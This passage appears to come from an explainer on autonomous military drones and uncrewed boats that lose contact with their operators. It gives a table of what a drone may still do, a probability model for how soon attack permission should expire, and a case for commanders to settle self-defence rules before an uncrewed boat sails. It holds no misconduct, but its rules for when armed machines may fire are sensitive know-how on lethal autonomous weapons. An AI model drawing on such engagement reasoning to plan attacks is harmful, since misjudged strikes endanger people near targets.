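| Continuing surveillance | The drone follows its last plan until a set time, then returns |
| Attacking a target the operator has already selected | The drone continues only until the permission expires |
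| Selecting a new target | The drone doesn't |

Permission to attack needs an expiry time because the commander's information gets older. Suppose that something happens near a target about once an hour, on average, that would make the commander cancel the attack, such as a bus arriving. If these events are equally likely at any moment, the chance that at least one has happened after *t* minutes is:

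1 − *e*^(−*t*/60)

The chance is 8% after five minutes, 28% after 20 minutes and 63% after an hour. A commander willing to accept a 5% chance should let the permission expire after about three minutes. For a radar on an empty island, where such an event might happen once a week, the same 5% limit would allow more than eight hours. The drone can't set the time limit well unless it can detect what has changed, so a person should set it before the link fails.

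The hardest case is an attack on a boat that has lost its link to its operator. If the boat has a crew, they can decide how to respond. An uncrewed boat that waits for its operator may be sunk, but no crew would die. It should therefore need stronger evidence before it fires than a crewed ship does, unless other people depend on it for protection. The directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review on the condition that an operator supervises them and can stop an engagement, and a boat that has lost its link has no such operator. Its commanders should decide before it sails whether it may defend itself without an operator, against which kinds of attack and for how long.
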